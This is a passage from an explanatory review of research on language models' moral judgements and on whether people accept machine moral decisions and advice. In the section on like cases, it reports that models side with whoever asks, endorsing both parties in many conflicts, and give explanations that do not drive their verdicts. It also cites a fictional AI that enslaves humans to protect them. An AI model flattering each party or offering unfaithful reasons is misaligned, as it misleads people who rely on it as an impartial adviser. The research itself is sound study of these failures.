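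Hadi Hosseini, who led *Who Gets the Kidney?*, suggested that people may choose a coin flip because they don't want to accept agency. If so, some of their indecision is reluctance to take responsibility and is weak evidence of how close the two claims are. A machine without that reluctance would not obviously be worse, unless it presented a close call as an easy one, as these models seem to have done.

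### The same case in other words

The best-known study of rewording is *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Dolan (2025) describes its four parts in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The first compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to legalise assisted suicide or blow the whistle on an employer. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the participants did, even when acting would help more people.

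In the second part of the study, researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent forms and recruited 474 more people. The models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so a user could reverse the advice by asking whether to stay silent instead of whether to speak up. People showed no such tendency. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong.

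The last part of the study compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1, to find the cause of the two biases. The version that had only learned to predict text and the version trained on data from psychology experiments showed neither bias, but the version that developers had tuned to be a chatbot showed both strongly. That tuning relies heavily on human raters, who normally compare two or more answers to the same question. A cautious "no" can look sensible to a rater who doesn't see that the model also answered "no" to the opposite question.

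Even the labels on the options can change a model's answers. Kazuhiro Takemoto put tens of thousands of Moral Machine scenarios to language models and concluded that most of them broadly shared human preferences, such as saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg repeated the test and found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preferences. They also found that Takemoto's scenarios had distributed features unevenly between the two labels. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" could therefore appear to have a preference about age or sex. When they balanced the scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several features and seemed to choose at random. When one option was plainly better, the same models did well however the researchers phrased the question. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might be more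 consistent, but the study gives reason to doubt any claim, based on one prompt, that a machine has a particular moral view.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran the largest of these tests. They took 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum, had another model rewrite each in 11 ways, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what repetition alone would produce, since the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of unaltered posts. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, altered 24.3%.

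Some of that larger figure may come from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each format. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, or where the instructions appeared, the verdicts under any two arrangements matched just 67.6% of the time. Their sample was balanced to include each type of verdict equally, so it probably had a higher share of ambiguous cases than usual. Even so, designers choose such arrangements for convenience, and few would expect the choice to affect moral verdicts.

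In Madur's study, by contrast, every model gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to measure precisely how often verdicts change. Madur also asked for yes-or-no verdicts, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva offered categories such as "everyone is at fault", which make small shifts visible. The newer models may well be more consistent, but the difference in results doesn't establish that.

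### When the answer ought to change

A machine can also fail by giving the same answer to questions that have similar wording but different meanings. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The table shows the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini before and after the change.

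| Original act | Changed act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 to −1.4 | 3.9 to 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.9 to 0.5 | −3.9 to −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.8 to 1.2 | −4.0 to −1.6 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. Ratings from Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, moved by about 1.2 points. The researchers concluded that the models respond more to how similar the words are than to how similar the acts are. The four models had modest abilities even by 2025 standards, and some of the altered scenarios are bizarre (one involves an elderly mosquito), so current models might do much better.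 But GPT-4o-mini would have scored very well on a test that only checked whether answers stayed the same.

### Like cases and stated principles

Madur also tested whether models judge similar cases the same way, using ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed in details such as a person's race, religion or job. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict changed between versions in three scenarios, GPT-5.5's in two, and Claude's and Gemini's in one each. With reasoning on, each model's verdict changed in one scenario. The scenarios also varied criminal history and age, which some people consider relevant, so not every difference is clearly a fault. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran a much larger test, with 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas in which the people differed in characteristics that discrimination law protects. They found significant biases in every model, and the favoured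 groups depended on the model and the dilemma.

Models also tend to side with whoever is asking. If two flatmates each describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, a consistent chatbot would blame the same person both times. Earlier research cited by van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models endorsed both sides in nearly half of such conflicts. This may be the most important failure for anyone who hopes that a machine could settle disputes, because each party would believe that an impartial judge had agreed with them.

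Testing whether verdicts fit general principles is harder. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models to judge variants of a scenario from within one school of thought, such as utilitarianism. They translated the answers into formal logic with help from another AI system and human annotators, then checked pairs of answers for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school. The study used only three variants per scenario, and some of the apparent contradictions may be reasonable distinctions because the variants raised slightly different moral tensions. These limitations probably don't fully explain a rate as high as 78%.

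Other evidence suggests that the principles models state have little influence on their verdicts. Madur had each model name the ethical theory behind its answer. Turning reasoning on changed the named theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios and the verdict in only 1% to 9%, so the models often gave the same verdict for a different stated reason. Oliver and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models' answers to a questionnaire about abstract moral values did not correlate with their judgements of concrete cases. People's abstract values don't always match their concrete judgements either. But an explanation is useful to B only if the system would have decided differently had the explanation been false, and these results give B little reason to assume it would have.

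### Do different models agree with one another?

Different models make the same moral judgements on most questions. All five of Madur's models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Overall agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the American models, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed most closely.

On the other 21 scenarios, agreement was 0.08, barely above chance. Low agreement is unsurprising here, because Madur selected these scenarios for having produced disagreement. With reasoning, the models agreed on them in 6.7 out of 10 pairs, up from 5.4. But when researchers select the cases with the most disagreement and measure again, they should expect somewhat less disagreement even if nothing has improved. Overall agreement across the 100 scenarios hardly changed, at 0.79. The more reliable conclusion is that the models disagree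 mainly on cases that moral philosophers also dispute.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared models' choices about kidney allocation with people's. When one patient was better placed on every feature, the models picked the same patient as the great majority of people. When features conflicted, each model had its own fixed priorities. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of health or drinking, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People also usually put age before drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker who was seriously ill. In scenarios designed to be controversial, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and less to time spent waiting. On that evidence, patient B, who has waited six years, would probably do better with a human panel.

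A hospital that uses one of these models may treat all its patients alike. But a patient's chances would depend on which company supplied the model, much as they might once have depended on which surgeon was on duty. They could also change with an update, as the move from GPT-4o to o1-mini shows. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that people trust ChatGPT as a brand and usually assume a new version is an improvement, so many would not notice that the advice had changed.

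### What consistency is worth

People can plan around a consistent decision-maker. They can also challenge it, because a patient who knows how earlier cases were decided can show that the latest decision is inconsistent with them. Consistency also protects people from luck. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 imaginary cases. There were only 3 cases in which all the judges agreed that the offender should go to prison. Few people would defend that variation, whatever they think about sentencing.

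Nokhiz and colleagues observe that the main schools of moral theory all assume some consistency: rule-based ethics requires principles that apply to everyone, consequentialism requires stable rankings of outcomes, and virtue ethics requires a character that doesn't change with the phrasing of a question. Anyone can also recognise a contradiction as evidence of error without knowing the right answer. If a chatbot advises both for and against the same act in the same circumstances, at least one piece of advice is bad.

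A model can judge consistently and still judge badly, as it would if it always chose the patient whose surname came first in the alphabet. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made a model more consistent by training it on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments that it preferred itself. When they tested it on other material, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3% before training. Its advice also became more direct. But it took the narrator's side about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), accepted users' framing of their problems more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and was slightly worse at picking the moral of a fable from five options (53.4%, down from 56.5%).

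The study used a small model, and the result may not hold for large ones. But putting four worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model more consistent than the trained one, even when the examples were arbitrary. This kind of consistency is therefore easy to produce, and a company could advertise it without having improved its model's moral judgement.

Consistent errors do more harm at scale. Suppose human panels and a machine each decide a million cases and get 5% wrong. If the panels' 50,000 errors are scattered at random, a patient who loses unfairly can ask for a second panel and will probably get the right decision. The machine's 50,000 errors might all fall on people with the same unusual illness, and asking it again would return the same answer. Such a pattern is easier to find than scattered mistakes, if someone looks for it. But correcting a language model is harder than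 editing a written formula, because it requires further training, which can unintentionally change other verdicts.

A model that always gives the same verdict can also hide how divided people are. *Who Gets the Kidney?* raises the concern that this makes one option look authoritative when it is only one of several that reasonable people would choose, and suggests that models should reflect the spread of human judgement. This is right for a system that advises, which could report that five people in six would choose A. It makes little sense for a system that decides, because giving A the kidney five times in six would treat identical cases differently, which is the fault that consistency is supposed to remove. An openly announced lottery between equal claims can be fair, because everyone knows the odds and has agreed to them or can object, but GPT-4o's answers to the trolley question were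 in effect an unannounced lottery.

### Concepts that are too rigid or too open

Consistency also depends on what the words in a moral rule mean. Arvan argues that this leaves designers with three bad options. One is to fix the meaning of each concept, which makes the machine consistent but often leads it to do things that almost everyone rejects. A robot that could never initiate physical force against anyone, for example, could not drag a person off an unsafe bridge. Programmers could add exceptions, but people disagree about which ones to include.

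If designers instead let the machine interpret its concepts, it may find an interpretation that justifies something terrible. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that its duty to keep humans from harm requires enslaving them. Forbidding that interpretation would make the machine too rigid again, because Arvan thinks even temporary enslavement could be justified if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. The remaining option is to let the machine learn what its concepts mean from how people behave, but he expects it would also learn to lie and steal, and do both better than people do.

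Language models mostly follow the last of these routes, with some written principles added. Arvan wrote before they were in common use, and his prediction looks too pessimistic for ordinary cases, where models usually agree with nearly everyone. But the tests contain examples of both of the other problems. GPT-4o-mini is too rigid when it condemns removing an elder's beard, even for a shave. A chatbot that agrees with each flatmate in turn is too flexible, because its concept of fault can fit whoever is speaking.

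Arvan proposes that machines settle what moral terms mean as he thinks people do, by imagining how past and future situations might turn out and by repeatedly negotiating with others over how to apply a principle. He expects machines to do this more reliably than people because they could simulate more possibilities. Such a machine would be less consistent over time, because each renegotiation could change what counts as harm or need. A patient in B's position might lose this year and win five years later with the same file. Courts accept a similar loss of consistency when they overrule a precedent, but they have to publish their reasons.

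## Do people want machines to make moral decisions?

In experiments, people mostly disapprove of machines making life-and-death decisions, even when the decision turns out well. A patient might object to a hospital's software making such a choice even if the hospital removed every inconsistency from it. But people who face a hard moral choice of their own hand it to an AI more often than to another person. Both findings can be true because people can believe a machine shouldn't decide and still want to avoid deciding themselves.

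### The evidence of aversion

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) provides the best-known evidence of this disapproval. In most of its studies, each participant read about one decision-maker, either human or machine, and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for this decision-maker to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. The permissibility score is the average of the three ratings, with the last one reversed. This score comes close to measuring perceived legitimacy, because the statements are about who should decide, not whether the participant would use the machine.

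In the driving study, participants read that either a human driver or "an autonomous computer program" would make the life-and-death decisions in a new model of car. The parole study compared a supercomputer called CompNet with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. In the medical studies, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military studies, either CompNet or a colonel fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad, but the missile misses him and kills four children.

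| Decision | Machine | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions in driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| Surgery after which the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Surgery after which the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

The effect size (Cohen's d) is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, so most of these gaps are large. The missile scores come from a second run of that study, which left out the first run's descriptions of the colonel as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Those descriptions might have prompted people to reject the computer, but removing them made little difference. The study of the fatal operation included them.

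Bigman and Gray define aversion as finding a machine's decision less acceptable than a person's, so people can rate a machine far below a person without rejecting it outright. The driving program scored 2.80, just below the midpoint of the scale, which means people were nearly neutral about it. They were very favourable to human drivers. They were not enthusiastic, however, about a doctor deciding alone for a child who then died. People rejected the machine much more clearly in the parole and missile strike cases.

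To test whether people dislike machine decisions only because they expect bad outcomes, Bigman and Gray told participants how the decisions turned out. In a further missile study with 485 people, half read that the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. The good outcome raised the average score across both decision-makers from 2.37 to 3.08, but did not significantly narrow the gap between them. The gap also remained when Jason recovered. Still, one good result doesn't show that a machine is reliable, and participants may have thought that HealthComp got lucky.

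### What reduces it

Success rates are better evidence of reliability. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose whether a doctor or a machine should decide about a patient's operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the machine, but more than a quarter still chose the doctor, whose decisions went wrong five times as often.

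The advantage disappeared in another study, where people saw only one decision-maker. HealthComp's permissibility score was not significantly higher with a 95% success rate than with 75%. A doctor with an average record scored 2.94 and the expert machine 2.63, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Bigman and Gray's explanation is that a difference in expertise is easier to notice in a direct comparison. That is probably part of it, but everyone in the study had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time, so they could still make the comparison. The question was also different. Someone can think that machines should not make such decisions and still pick the machine if the only alternative is a doctor who is more likely to be wrong.

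People may also hold machines to a standard that humans don't meet. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) describes a survey in which Germans guessed that human experts make mistakes in 20–30% of their predictions about reoffending or loan defaults. Experts probably make more mistakes than that, yet respondents wanted machines to have an error rate below 10%. In a survey of American drivers, the median respondent claimed to be in the best quarter of drivers, and respondents wanted self-driving cars to be far safer than the average human driver.

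Keeping a human in charge made the machine more acceptable. When 100 people could choose who should decide about Jason, 4 chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people apparently want a person to decide using the machine's information. But the study did not specify how often Dr Jones would overrule HealthComp, so the doctor's control might be only nominal.

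### Do people object because machines lack minds?

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to mind perception, the degree to which people see something as able to think (agency) and feel (experience). Participants in the parole study used a five-point scale to rate the decision-maker on abilities such as planning, foresight, compassion and guilt. CompNet scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray argue that people want moral decisions to come from someone who can both think and feel, and that they see machines as limited thinkers that feel almost nothing.

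The researchers tested the explanation with mediation analysis. This first estimates how much replacing the human with a machine lowers ratings of mind. It then estimates how much permissibility rises with perceived mind among people who read about the same decision-maker. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the gap in permissibility that perceived mind could account for. This was about 60% in the parole study, nearly all of it through agency, and about 80% in the first missile study, mostly through experience. When Jason recovered, only agency had a significant effect. Perceived mind was therefore related to the aversion in all these analyses, but the part of the mind that mattered varied.

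These studies also can't show that perceived mind causes the aversion. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, but not to see more or less mind in it. People who already disapprove of CompNet may rate it lower on mind for that reason, especially in the surgery and missile studies, which asked about mind after permissibility. Participants saw more mind in the decision-maker when the missile strike succeeded than when it failed, so their ratings may partly reflect approval of the result. An unmeasured factor, such as worry that a machine can't be held accountable, could also lower ratings of both mind and permissibility.

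Another problem is that almost everyone gave the machines the lowest possible score for experience. Because those answers varied so little, the estimate of how much experience matters must come mostly from people who rated a human.

Experiments that change perceived mind are more informative, and Bigman and Gray ran two. One described Colonel Jones as having high or low agency and high or low experience. People found it more permissible for him to decide when he had high agency (3.27 against 2.71) or high experience (3.24 against 2.76). In the other, HealthComp either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it could feel them. The expressive version raised its experience score from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility did not rise significantly (2.29 to 2.43). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerved people, which cancelled out any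 benefit. Participants may also not have believed that it had feelings, as 1.95 is still a low score. There is therefore good evidence that perceived mind affects how people judge human decision-makers, but weaker evidence that it explains why they reject machines. The later section on deference discusses whether a good moral judge needs feelings.

These studies have other limits. The participants were Americans and Canadians on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who earned 20 or 30 cents for reading a short story about strangers. Bigman and Gray did not include any non-moral decisions for comparison, so people might have objected just as much to a machine making those. The machines were also unlike today's. Participants in the parole study saw a picture of a supercomputer, and the medical studies described HealthComp as "statistics-based". Few people in 2018 had used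 a machine that could discuss Jason's case in ordinary language.

### Handing over one's own decision

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) put 5,639 people in the position of the decision-maker. About 800 of them, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, took part in a first experiment. The rest came from German and American samples that matched each country's population by age and gender, and in the United States also by ethnicity.

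Participants chose between two real donations, either $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. As in a trolley problem, doing nothing led to one outcome, the net, and participants had to act to choose the supplements. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten.

Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, half of them to an AI and half to another participant, whose choice the researchers would copy. Participants learned nothing about how the AI worked or who the other person was. Anyone who delegated would never find out where the money went. The second experiment also included a version with an imaginary donation.

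| | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another person |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second experiment, all participants | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| … real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| … imaginary donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

The preference for the AI over another person was similar in Germany and the United States and did not vary significantly with age or gender. But most people in every group kept the decision for themselves.

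Hüholt and Szech think many of those who delegated were shedding responsibility. People who found the decision very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy. Delegators also wanted and felt less responsibility than those who decided for themselves, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The gap was another quarter of a point wider for those who delegated to the AI. Delegating may have relieved people of responsibility, or people who felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

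Random assignment gives stronger evidence. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do so more when the decision is real. Participants delegated more real decisions than imaginary ones to an AI, but fewer to another person. They also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when they could delegate a real donation to it, and at 2.63 when the donation was imaginary. When the delegate was a person, this rating was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people who wanted to avoid responsibility persuaded themselves that the AI was good at moral decisions. Participants knew nothing about this AI that could have contradicted that belief. However, the shift is small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale.

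The reasons people gave partly contradict this account. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%, though these are rough because only 27 people did so. Hüholt and Szech argue that believing in the AI's superior judgement may itself be an excuse, since nobody had any evidence for it. But some people probably did just trust the AI more than a stranger. Trust alone would not explain why making the donation real increased delegation to the AI, so both motives seem to have mattered.

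### Why both results can hold

A surgeon might say in a survey that software should never choose between two patients, but might be relieved to follow its ranking when she has to choose and both families are waiting outside. Bigman and Gray's participants were like the surgeon answering the survey. They had no decision to escape, so letting the machine decide brought them no relief. For Hüholt and Szech's participants, delegating removed a burden.

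The low ratings of AI's moral ability suggest that the same person could easily give both answers. In the terms used here, Bigman and Gray measured something close to perceived legitimacy, while Hüholt and Szech measured use, which is one form of acceptance. Either can occur without the other.

The studies also used different human alternatives to the machine, which may matter as much as the participants' role. Bigman and Gray compared the machine with a doctor, an army officer and an expert committee, all of whom have training and an official position. Hüholt and Szech compared it with a randomly chosen stranger. They argue that expertise matters less in a moral dilemma without a clear right answer. But people may still think that a doctor, unlike a stranger, has the standing to make the decision. A study could test this more directly by letting people delegate a hard medical choice to either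 an AI or an experienced doctor.

Neither experiment asked the people whom the decision would affect. Hüholt and Szech cite a study of a hypothetical lay-off decision, in which people deciding for themselves were more willing to delegate to an AI than those acting on someone else's behalf, while the employees at risk generally preferred a human. If that pattern is common, hospital staff could eagerly adopt a system for ranking patients while the patients object to it, so the staff's enthusiasm would be poor evidence that patients accept the system.

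People's judgments about how a machine should decide also depend on their roles. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, but preferred not to ride in one. In a social dilemma, each person does better by putting themselves first, but everyone does worse if they all do. Suppose some cars always protect their passenger, even if that kills three pedestrians. A buyer is safer in such a car whatever other people drive. But buyers are pedestrians too, and if everyone owned one, more people would die overall.

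So people may refuse to buy cars that follow the rule they endorse for everyone. This could lead to more deaths even if unavoidable crashes of this kind are very rare. As Bonnefon and colleagues point out in their review, self-driving cars can only prevent accidents if people use them, and consumers may avoid cars that resolve dilemmas in ways they dislike.

### Who gets the blame?

Someone who delegates to a machine to avoid responsibility may or may not escape blame. Bonnefon and colleagues report that, across many experiments, people tend to judge a crash as more severe and less acceptable when a self-driving car causes it than when a human driver causes the same crash, and they blame the car more.

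People outside North America react this way too. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier study of 325 Chinese participants who read about a partly automated car killing a pedestrian. On a scale from 1 to 10, blame averaged 7.92 when the automated system had caused the crash and 7.42 when the human driver had. However, the question in the machine version was about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". Participants may have been blaming a company, which can be negligent in ways that software can't, so this small difference is weak evidence of a bias against machines themselves.

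In other research that Chu and colleagues describe, American participants judged a driverless car's actions as more harmful than a person's, even in accidents that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree. Language models may also have learned to judge machines more harshly. When Chu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Chinese scenario, it rated the machine's blame at 9.01 and the human driver's at 8.30. A court or insurer that asked a chatbot for a neutral view of such a crash might therefore get an answer that reflects the public's view. The older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in that scenario, so the effect varies between models.

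The pattern reverses in other situations. People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they suspect the person did it intentionally. Groups that expect biased treatment from people may be the least averse to machine decisions, according to Bonnefon and colleagues. When a human and a machine both fail to prevent a crash, people usually blame the human more. Most of that evidence is about cars, but if the same is true in hospitals, a surgeon who approves a bad ranking would get most of the blame.

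People may also expect a machine to choose differently from a person in a dilemma. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, tested this in 2016 with a story about a runaway train in a coal mine. In the story, a repairman or a robot can either let the train kill four miners or divert it onto a track where it will kill one. People blamed a human more for diverting the train, but a robot more for doing nothing. They seem to forgive a person who can't bring himself to kill, but expect a robot to minimize deaths.

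This difference appeared when the illustrations showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when they showed a humanoid one. Related studies found that it could also disappear if the text emphasized the single miner who would die. Results about "robots" or "AI" may therefore depend a great deal on what participants picture, and an assistant that chats on a phone resembles neither of the illustrated robots.

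### Enforcing a rule that someone else made

People may accept a machine more readily when it applies a rule, such as how much weight to give waiting time, than when it sets one. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues tested how people react to AI that enforces moral rules humans have already made.

In the first four studies, participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI or a human executive to check that it behaved ethically, for instance by inspecting how it made its shoes. The stories mentioned that cheating would be profitable. People were more willing to buy from the company when the AI did the checking, although the difference was usually modest (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale in the first study). The result also held among 396 students at an Australian university. A study about a bank combined participants'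 willingness to become customers with their ratings of whether the checker's role was appropriate. The average was 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the human, and participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives.

The researchers think this lack of suspicion explains the preference. In their fourth study, they tried to confirm this by telling some participants that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. That should have removed the AI's advantage, but it stayed about the same size. People still suspected the human more, so the study neither confirmed the explanation nor ruled it out.

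A final study asked 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes in each of two roles, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 47 for enforcing existing labour standards and 34 for deciding what the standards should be. People were more open to AI as an enforcer, but on average they did not prefer it to a human in either role. Answers varied widely, which suggests that many people had strong preferences in opposite directions. The score of 34 also suggests that the aversion Bigman and Gray found in 2018 has persisted since the arrival of chatbots.

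The AI may have done better in the earlier studies because its rival was a company executive with a financial reason to ignore wrongdoing. The final study used a human called Everett, who was not described as an executive. This makes the finding less general, but it still suggests that people may welcome an AI enforcer where they distrust the humans who would otherwise do the job. When explaining their answers, 35% of those who judged the enforcer's role mentioned AI's lack of selfish motives, compared with 18% of those who judged the role of setting standards. The most common explanation in the second group was that moral questions need human feeling or judgement.

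In the kidney case, this suggests that patients who distrusted the hospital's managers might let software apply a weight of 1 to everyone but still want people to choose the weight.

### Do people want to know the reasons?

B could learn from an explanation which weight the system had used. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, ran two experiments, with 393 and 492 Americans, on whether people ask for an explanation. Participants read about a self-driving car that couldn't avoid an accident, and they said what the car should do. They then saw what the AI had decided and could click to read an explanation. The accident would hurt people in the moral version and only damage property in the neutral version.

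Between 85% and 88% of people asked for the explanation, and the moral and neutral versions did not differ significantly. Demand was so high partly because the explanation was free and everyone had to wait a minute and a half whether they read it or not. Busy people might ask for it much less often. After all, people who delegated a donation in the experiments by Hüholt and Szech had agreed not to learn even the outcome.

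The moral version made people more anxious about what they might read, but that anxiety did not significantly reduce requests for the explanation. The effect of disagreeing with the AI was less certain. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with a moral decision seemed less likely to ask for the explanation (77%, compared with 91% of those who disagreed with a neutral one), but only 50 participants disagreed. In the second experiment, which balanced agreement and disagreement, 87% of those who disagreed with a moral decision asked for the explanation, compared with 85% of those who agreed.

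People's motives predicted their behaviour better than the type of decision did. Those who said they wanted to understand the situation accurately were more likely to ask for the explanation. Those who wanted to defend their first judgement were less likely to ask, perhaps especially when the AI had contradicted them, though the evidence for this was inconclusive. The participants had nothing to gain or lose from the car's decision, whereas a patient who has just been denied a kidney has much more reason to read the explanation and a much stronger judgement to defend.

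## Do people trust and follow moral advice from machines?

People who object to a machine making a moral decision may still be willing to hear its advice, because an adviser leaves the decision to them. Studies have measured responses to such advice in several ways, with conflicting results. People say they trust human moral advisers more than machines. But when they read a machine's advice, they often rate it as highly as an expert's, and in several experiments they followed it as readily as advice from a person.

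### How good does the advice seem?

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why some act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 the other. The participants did not know this, and only seven later guessed that a machine was involved. Among other questions, they answered which passage they agreed with more and which author seemed more trustworthy.

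Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of the ten measures, including fairness and virtue, though not compassion. The preference was modest, with the average participant agreeing with GPT-4 in about two more pairs out of ten than with the student. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68. But few people would disagree about some of the acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint. In those cases, participants were probably judging how well each passage explained a verdict they already shared.

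Two other studies used harder questions and compared AI advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. In a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), according to the technology news site The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's higher overall than Appiah's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked 187 people, including business students and a panel of scholars and clergy, to compare Appiah's advice with GPT-4's. They found no significant difference in how useful people thought the advice was, but when people had to choose, 57% chose GPT-4's.

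According to Scientific American, GPT-4's training data included many of Appiah's earlier columns, though not the dilemmas in the study, and Terwiesch said that the model had learned to "pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the researchers' business school, reports that Appiah attributes the good ratings to the model being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". If he is right, the ratings are unsurprising, because advice close to the average view will seem sensible to most readers. The ratings are also weak evidence that the advice is correct, just as agreeing with the majority did not show that MoralDM was right. Someone with an unusual view, as B may have, could find the same advice worse than a human's.

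### Does it matter who people think wrote it?

Outside experiments, people who ask a chatbot for advice usually know they are talking to a machine. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied the effect of believing that an answer came from a machine. They asked 230 people to read answers to moral and non-moral questions, guess whether a person or a machine had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. The machine answers came from two old models in the GPT-3.5 family. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71% of the time with people and the newer model.

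When a scenario involved harming someone with one's own hands, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, participants agreed more with the machines' answers than with the human ones, although the difference was significant only for the newer model. But across the whole experiment, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had written them. The researchers suggest that people favour their own group, so when they like a machine's answer, they credit it to a human.

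That may be right, but the participants were guessing who wrote each answer, and their opinion of an answer could also have influenced their guess. Someone who finds an answer cold or absurd may conclude that a machine wrote it. The wording of the answers gives some support for this explanation. Participants tended to disagree with answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", which are typical of weighing costs against benefits, and in one set of answers they also took such words as signs of a machine.

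Experiments that assign the label at random avoid the problem. In *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read advice written by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that it came from another online worker. Those who knew the true source rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it. The advice was not specifically moral. The title of *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice* suggests that in other cases people may devalue the adviser more than the advice.

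People seem to dislike the idea of moral advice from machines more than the advice itself. *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), a Knowledge at Wharton article on the study by Meincke and colleagues, reports that most people would not choose to take ethical advice from a computer but feel more positively about it once they see how good it can be.

### What people say about trust

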